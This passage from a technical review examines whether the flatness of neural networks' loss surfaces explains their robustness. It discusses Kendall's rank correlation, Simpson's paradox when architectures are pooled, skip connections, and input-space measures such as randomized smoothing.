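However, all eight were trained with early stopping, while Stutz and colleagues trained their own networks to the end by default. They had found that early stopping makes networks both flatter and more robust, so early stopping alone could explain the difference between the two groups.

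Among the eight networks themselves, the relationship was reversed, and sharper networks tended to be more robust. The most robust network had a robust error of 40.8% and the highest average-case sharpness, 0.70, while the least robust had a robust error of 57.6% and a sharpness of 0.30. The rank correlation of sharpness was −0.81 with robust loss and −0.59 with robust error.

One of the eight networks makes predictions with unusually low confidence, so its clean loss is 1.84 even though it misclassifies only 14.9% of clean images. Leaving it out changes the correlations to −0.72 for robust loss and −0.83 for robust error, so it doesn't account for the reversal. These results don't support the original rule, but eight networks that differ in architecture, training method and training data are too few to establish the reverse.

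The group averages also give weaker support for a link between flatness and robustness than the overall trend does. The eight public networks had a mean robust error of 46.7% and a mean sharpness of 0.44, compared with 54.3% and 0.40 for the most robust third of the methods that Stutz and colleagues trained themselves. The public networks' robust error was almost eight points lower, even though they were no flatter. The check supports the broad claim that very sharp adversarially trained networks tend to be less robust, but it does not support using sharpness to rank architectures and provides little evidence about transformers.

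### No preferred range of sharpness

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers on several image datasets and found "no clear Goldilocks zone", meaning no range of sharpness values shared by the most robust networks. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks described earlier scored between 71.3% and 72.0% on corrupted images, although their relative flatness was 8.8 (a ResNet-18), 1,609 (a VGG-19) and 4,971 (another ResNet-18). Sharpness may not mean the same thing in every architecture, but that isn't the only reason for the spread, because the two ResNets differ more from each other than either does from the VGG. Training settings can also produce similarly robust networks with very different values.

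Mason-Williams and colleagues warn about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. In their data, unregularized networks with flatter minima had smaller generalization gaps, but this pattern was absent in networks trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation pooled across architectures can therefore reflect differences between the groups rather than an effect of sharpness within any of them.

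Sharpness may correlate more consistently with properties other than accuracy. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown examined 181 pretrained vision transformers and found that sharper models tended to respond more strongly to small input changes. The models were trained with cross-entropy, but the researchers measured sharpness with squared error because cross-entropy can make a network with large weights look deceptively flat. This suggests that sharpness can be informative across many versions of one architecture. However, a model's local sensitivity doesn't determine how often an attack or corruption changes its predicted label.

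### Skip connections

Skip connections, which carry a signal around one or more layers, are a common example of an architectural choice that flattens the loss surface. Li and colleagues used plots of the surface in 2018 to argue that skip connections prevent the chaotic, strongly non-convex surfaces that can appear in deep networks.

*PyHessian* (2019), which introduced a software tool for computing curvature, supports the claim with numerical measurements. Removing skip connections made the loss surface sharper in ResNets with 38 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and with 32 layers on CIFAR-100. Removing BatchNorm also made the 32-layer and 38-layer networks sharper. These comparisons are much closer to controlled experiments than a comparison between a ResNet and a transformer, because most of the architecture stays the same.

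The size of the effect still depends on the measure. Adding a skip connection around each weight of the two-weight network changes its output for positive x from abx to

f(x) = (1 + a)(1 + b)x

The network now computes f(x) = x when both weights are 0, because the skip connections pass the input through unchanged. The output still changes at a rate of 1 with each weight, so the Hessian trace is 4, the same as in the original network at a = b = 1. But adaptive sharpness falls from 4 to 0, because perturbations proportional to the weights leave a weight of zero unchanged.

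Both networks respond identically to every positive input. Their adaptive sharpness differs only because the signal has to pass through the weights in one network and not in the other. The same effect could explain part of what Li and colleagues plotted, since they scaled each step to the size of a filter's weights. It can't explain the results in *PyHessian*, which also appear in the ordinary Hessian trace. Skip connections therefore seem to flatten the loss surfaces of these deep networks, but that doesn't establish that they make the networks more robust.

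### Choosing an architecture by its flatness

Architecture search tries many network designs and keeps those with the best score. GeNAS and FlatNAS include flatness in that score, so they depend on comparing flatness between architectures. The widened network in the previous section shows how such a ranking can go wrong. All its versions compute the same function, but the version with one hidden unit is flattest by Hessian trace, while the version with four is flattest by the mean rise in loss under fixed-length noise.

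An architecture search can use an imperfect flatness score and still find good designs, especially if the candidates are similar and are trained in the same way. Success would show that the score is useful for those candidates, but not that flatness caused the improvement, because the score might favour designs that are wider or easier to train.

Researchers designing language models make similar comparisons. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) compares transformer variants by their largest Hessian eigenvalue, their Hessian trace divided by the number of weights, and a plot of the loss along a normalized random direction. It evaluates each model on the same batches, at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Using the same batches removes differences in the measurement data, but the eigenvalue and the trace still depend on how each variant scales its weights.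 Dividing the trace by the number of weights also makes a variant look flatter if it contains weights that don't affect its output.

In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) derived an exact formula for the Hessian trace of the last convolutional layer, which makes random estimates of it unnecessary. The formula applies to networks that average this layer's output over all positions in the image before applying a softmax. Because a convolution multiplies every patch of its input by the same weights, averaging the outputs gives the same logits as averaging the patches first and multiplying once. With cross-entropy, the trace for one image is then the doubt factor, Σ p_j(1 − p_j), times the squared length of the average patch. Taleghani and colleagues combine the formula with the sizes of the filters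 to obtain a version of relative flatness. They report that this measure correlates strongly with generalization in convolutional networks, and they propose using it to choose between models and to decide when to stop training.

In their experiments, the last layer has filters that cover one position at a time, so the formula is the same as for an ordinary last layer in Walter and colleagues' argument, with the averaged features in place of h. It would also apply to a transformer that averages its patch vectors before a linear classifier.

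Even when calculated exactly, the values are not comparable between architectures. The measure has two of the same weaknesses as relative flatness in an ordinary last layer. Scaling up a confident network's last layer can bring the measure close to zero, and the measure ignores how quickly the features change as the image changes.

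## How to test whether flatness explains robustness

Sharpness values from different architectures aren't on a common scale, so most studies use rankings. They test whether the sharper networks in a collection of trained networks tend to do worse. The result can depend heavily on which networks are included.

### Kendall's rank correlation and the pooling problem

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If the sharper of two networks has the higher error in C pairs and the lower error in D pairs, and there are n networks and no ties,

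τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is about 0 for a measure that predicts no better than chance. In the ImageNet comparison of six models, the flatter model was more robust to corruption in 13 of 15 pairs, so τ is (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73.

Suppose a researcher trains three networks of each of two architectures and gets these (invented) results:

| Architecture | Sharpness | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
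| A | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 52% |
| A | 3 | 54% |
| B | 11 | 40% |
| B | 12 | 42% |
| B | 13 | 44% |

Within each architecture, the flatter network in every pair is more robust, so Kendall's τ is 1. Pooling all six networks gives 15 pairs. The flatter network is still more robust in the six pairs from the same architecture, but in all nine mixed pairs the network from B is both sharper and more robust. The pooled τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −0.89, so pooling reverses the relationship found within each architecture, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

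The reversal also depends on the units. Dividing B's sharpness values by 20 makes its networks the flattest in the table and raises the pooled τ to 1, although the ranking within each architecture stays the same. Since no principle fixes the scale of one architecture's sharpness relative to another's, the pooled correlation here provides no evidence.

Pooling architectures can change the correlation in real collections of networks too. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, most of them adversarially. One of their measures, based on the size of the weights in each layer, ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for a WideResNet. Its correlation with the robust generalization gap (robust error on test images minus robust error on training images) was 0.18 for the pooled networks but averaged 0.37 within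 a single architecture.

### Changing one training setting at a time

A measure can also have a fairly high τ because it tracks a single influential setting. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random. Its τ would be 0.36 in the paper's collection of networks.

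To fix this, they compute τ only among networks that differ in one setting, and average the result over all values of the other settings. They do this for each setting and average again to get a score called Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* varied seven settings, with three values each, to produce 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. Without this rule, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

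Their best sharpness measure is the inverse of the largest worst-case weight perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10%, with each weight moving roughly in proportion to its size. Because it counts errors instead of measuring loss, scaling up the logits can't make a network look flatter. The last column of the table shows how well one could predict the gap without measuring anything, by assuming what practitioners usually expect, such as that more dropout makes it smaller.

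| Setting that varies | Worst-case sharpness | Average-case sharpness | Expected order of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

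Sharpness did better than the other families of measures in the study, and the worst-case version had a positive correlation in every row. These results support the flatness hypothesis about generalization. But for most settings, sharpness predicts the gap no better than the setting itself does. A high learning rate could lower both sharpness and test error without one affecting the other.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested whether a measure provides information about the gap beyond what any two of the settings provide. Worst-case sharpness scored highest among the measures they tested, at 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of five percentage points added scored 0.050.

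The rows for depth and width compare different architectures, so the correlations in them can depend on how a measure counts weights or layers. For example, the Fisher–Rao norm had a correlation of −0.55 when only depth varied. The norm includes a factor that increases with the number of layers, and the deeper networks in this collection generalized better, which probably explains much of the negative correlation.

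### The worst case instead of the average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's error across changes to the training settings. Suppose a measure orders 95% of pairs correctly under each of nine changes and gets every pair wrong under a tenth change. Its average error is 14.5%, which looks good, but it doesn't explain generalization under the tenth change.

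They treat each such change as a separate environment. An environment might consist of networks with three blocks of layers and networks with four, with all other settings the same. Ten training runs of each give 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure orders wrongly. A measure's final score is its sign-error in its worst environment.

They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and each measure failed completely in at least one environment. Changes in network width and depth were the hardest. An average-case sharpness measure that accounts for weight size did well when depth went from three blocks to four, but failed completely when it went from four to five.

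This standard is strict because a measure can get the worst possible score by failing in a single environment. Dziugaite and colleagues intend it to find failures, and some measures did have low error in large parts of the collection. Their six flatness measures were all average-case, so they did not test the worst-case measure that performed best in Jiang and colleagues' study.

They discarded environments in which the two groups' test errors were too close to tell apart, a step that deserves wider use. This left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width. Without this filter, a study would partly be scoring measures on how well they predict noise.

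### Comparing only networks on one loss surface

Andriushchenko and colleagues set a less strict requirement, which is to compare only networks on the same loss surface. The networks must have the same architecture, width, depth and underlying training set, but they may differ in how they were trained, including in their data augmentation.

This makes the test easier to pass, because it removes the hardest comparisons in the study by Dziugaite and colleagues. Sharpness still often failed the test, and the sharper networks sometimes did better on shifted data.

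A study can still cover more than one architecture under this rule. A researcher can compute τ separately for ResNets and for vision transformers and report both. A positive correlation in each would be good evidence that the relationship is general, without comparing the two sharpness scales.

### What a sound test holds fixed or reports

| Condition | What to do | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
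| Architecture | Compute τ separately for each architecture, width and depth | The choice of units decides the pooled result |
| Data points | Use the same unaugmented training images, in batches of the same size | Worst-case sharpness is higher when each small batch gets its own perturbation |
| Training loss | Stop at the same loss, or compare networks with similar losses | A network that fits its data loosely looks sharp |
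| Logit scale | Report sharpness for raw and normalized logits | A confident network looks flat |
| Optimizer | Keep the optimizer and learning rate the same, or report results for each | Sharpness reflects the limit that the step size imposes |
| Radius | Report several | A network can be flat nearby and steep further out |
| Clean accuracy | Compare robustness at similar clean accuracy | The more accurate network wins most robustness tests anyway |

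Matching the training loss is harder for adversarially trained networks, because different methods minimize different losses. Kim and colleagues instead grouped their networks by average loss on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1. This loss had a correlation of −0.78 with the robust generalization gap, so networks that fitted the attacked images more closely tended to have larger gaps.

The flatness score with the best result, based on how much weight noise a network tolerates on attacked images, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap across all networks. Within groups of networks with similar losses, that correlation averaged −0.19, and the averages for all seven flatness scores were between −0.25 and 0.05. This supports the suspicion that sharpness in adversarially trained networks mostly reflects how closely they fit the attacked images.

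However, the gap is a poor measure of robustness, because a network that misclassifies every attacked image in both training and testing has a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues found that the average-case sharpness of the robust loss, which Stutz and colleagues introduced, predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap. A study of whether flatness makes networks robust should therefore use robust error as its outcome.

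Another check is whether sharpness changes while robustness stays the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, propose this kind of check for any measure of generalization. They change one training setting, keep the data and architecture fixed, and see whether the measure changes much more than test error does. Their main example is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along every route from input to output and adds up the products. For a ResNet-50 trained with Adam on small training sets of clothing images, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while test error barely changed. This happened even though the path norm is unaffected by rescaling between rectifier layers.

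Zhang and Louis quantify the check by measuring how much a score varies among networks with nearly equal test error, then subtracting the variation due to random seeds. One could do the same for sharpness by comparing networks with nearly equal robust error.

### Changing sharpness on purpose

Even a perfect correlation between flatness and robustness would not show that flatness makes a network robust. The natural next step is to change the sharpness and measure whether robustness changes too.

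Changing sharpness after training is easy but uninformative, because rescaling the weights changes sharpness without changing robustness. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. It uses the shortest weight vector that separates the training examples by a fixed margin. The length of that vector helps predict errors on new data, but doubling it after training doesn't change any predictions. The vector is short because the classes are far apart, which is also why the classifier does well on new data.

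Opazo ran a version of this experiment during training. In five pairs of networks, one network's relative flatness score was about 100 times the other's because its last layer contained a shift that doesn't affect predictions. Both networks in each pair began to generalize at the same point in training.

If flatness matters, then, it has to matter through training. Pressure towards flat minima would have to lead the network to a different and more robust function. To test that, a researcher would train networks with and without the pressure and keep as much as possible the same:

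- the starting weights and the order of the training data, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did
- the fit to the training data, on clean images and, for adversarial training, on attacked ones
- clean accuracy and the scale of the logits
- the amount of computation

The pressure must also have the same effect on two networks that make identical predictions. The regularizer that Han and colleagues used does not meet this condition. Opazo also shows that training can raise the regularizer's score without changing any prediction, because each step multiplies the average row of the last layer's weights by a factor greater than 1. In five CIFAR-10 runs with no limit on the average row, the row passed Opazo's threshold for runaway growth in the fourth epoch.

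A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that SGD already favors some minima over others, and nobody can turn this bias off. If adding a penalty on sharpness makes no difference, SGD may already have been keeping sharpness low without it.

A positive result needs a control, because a method that flattens the loss surface will usually change something else too. One option is a second method that limits the fit to the training data by the same amount but doesn't change sharpness. Testing the flattening method at several strengths would also help. If flatness is responsible, robustness should rise as measured sharpness falls and level off when it does.

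### Measuring robustness in the input space

Architectures such as a ResNet and a vision transformer have no common unit for their weights, but they can take the same images as input, so measurements in units of the input can be compared directly.

The simplest measure is robust error under one attack budget. An attack can miss a change that would fool the network, so the measured error is a lower limit on the true error. Kim and colleagues used a ten-step attack because AutoAttack needed too much compute for so many networks, but gradient attacks like this one can fail against a network with very large logits.

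The networks must also receive images of the same resolution. A budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a total change of length 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, but 12.2 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead of an attack result. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change to the image shorter than

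R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula is easiest to understand for a flat decision boundary at distance R, where noise stays on the correct side with probability Φ(R/σ). A flat boundary turns out to be the worst case, so the same p guarantees at least that distance for a boundary of any shape. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

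Estimating p takes a lot of computation. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified rises to 0.95, but a test set of 10,000 images then needs a billion classifications. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, and it is weak for networks that handle noise badly.

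A third measure extends the last layer's label guarantee to the whole network. It starts from the gap m between the top two logits. Let K be the fastest rate at which this gap can shrink anywhere within some distance r of the image. K is the gap's local Lipschitz constant. After an input change δ shorter than r, the gap is still at least m − K‖δ‖, so the second class can't overtake the first within

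R = m/K

as long as R is no larger than r. The scale of the logits cancels here too, because multiplying every logit by α multiplies both the gap and its rate of change by α:

αm / αK = m/K

As in the last layer, a full guarantee uses the rival class with the smallest fraction.

This measure also does not depend on how a network is built. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when max(0, x) is above 0.5. At x = 1 the output is 0.5 above the threshold and changes at a rate of 1, so the radius is 0.5. The radius is the same for the one-weight network, the two-weight network at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), and the version with four copies of the hidden unit, although their Hessian traces are 2, 4, 200 and 8.5, respectively.

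K is hard to estimate. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input gives a safe upper limit, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers can double a change, the limit is about a million. The steepest slope found by sampling points around the image is a much more realistic estimate, but sampling may miss a steeper slope, and then the computed radius is too large. Two architectures can be compared on this measure only if K is estimated by the same method for both, and even then the estimate may be looser for one of them.

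These measurements depend only on the finished function, so they can't explain how training produced a robust network or distinguish the effect of SAM from that of augmentation or a higher learning rate. Finding that networks with a large certified radius have low robust error would also explain little, because both describe how far an image is from a decision boundary.

A researcher could train ResNets and vision transformers with several strengths of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), measure the change in sharpness separately within each architecture, and measure the change in robustness in the same input units for both. If robustness rose as sharpness fell in both architectures, with other conditions matched, that would be evidence for a shared effect of flatness. This test would not require deciding whether the ResNet or the transformer is flatter.
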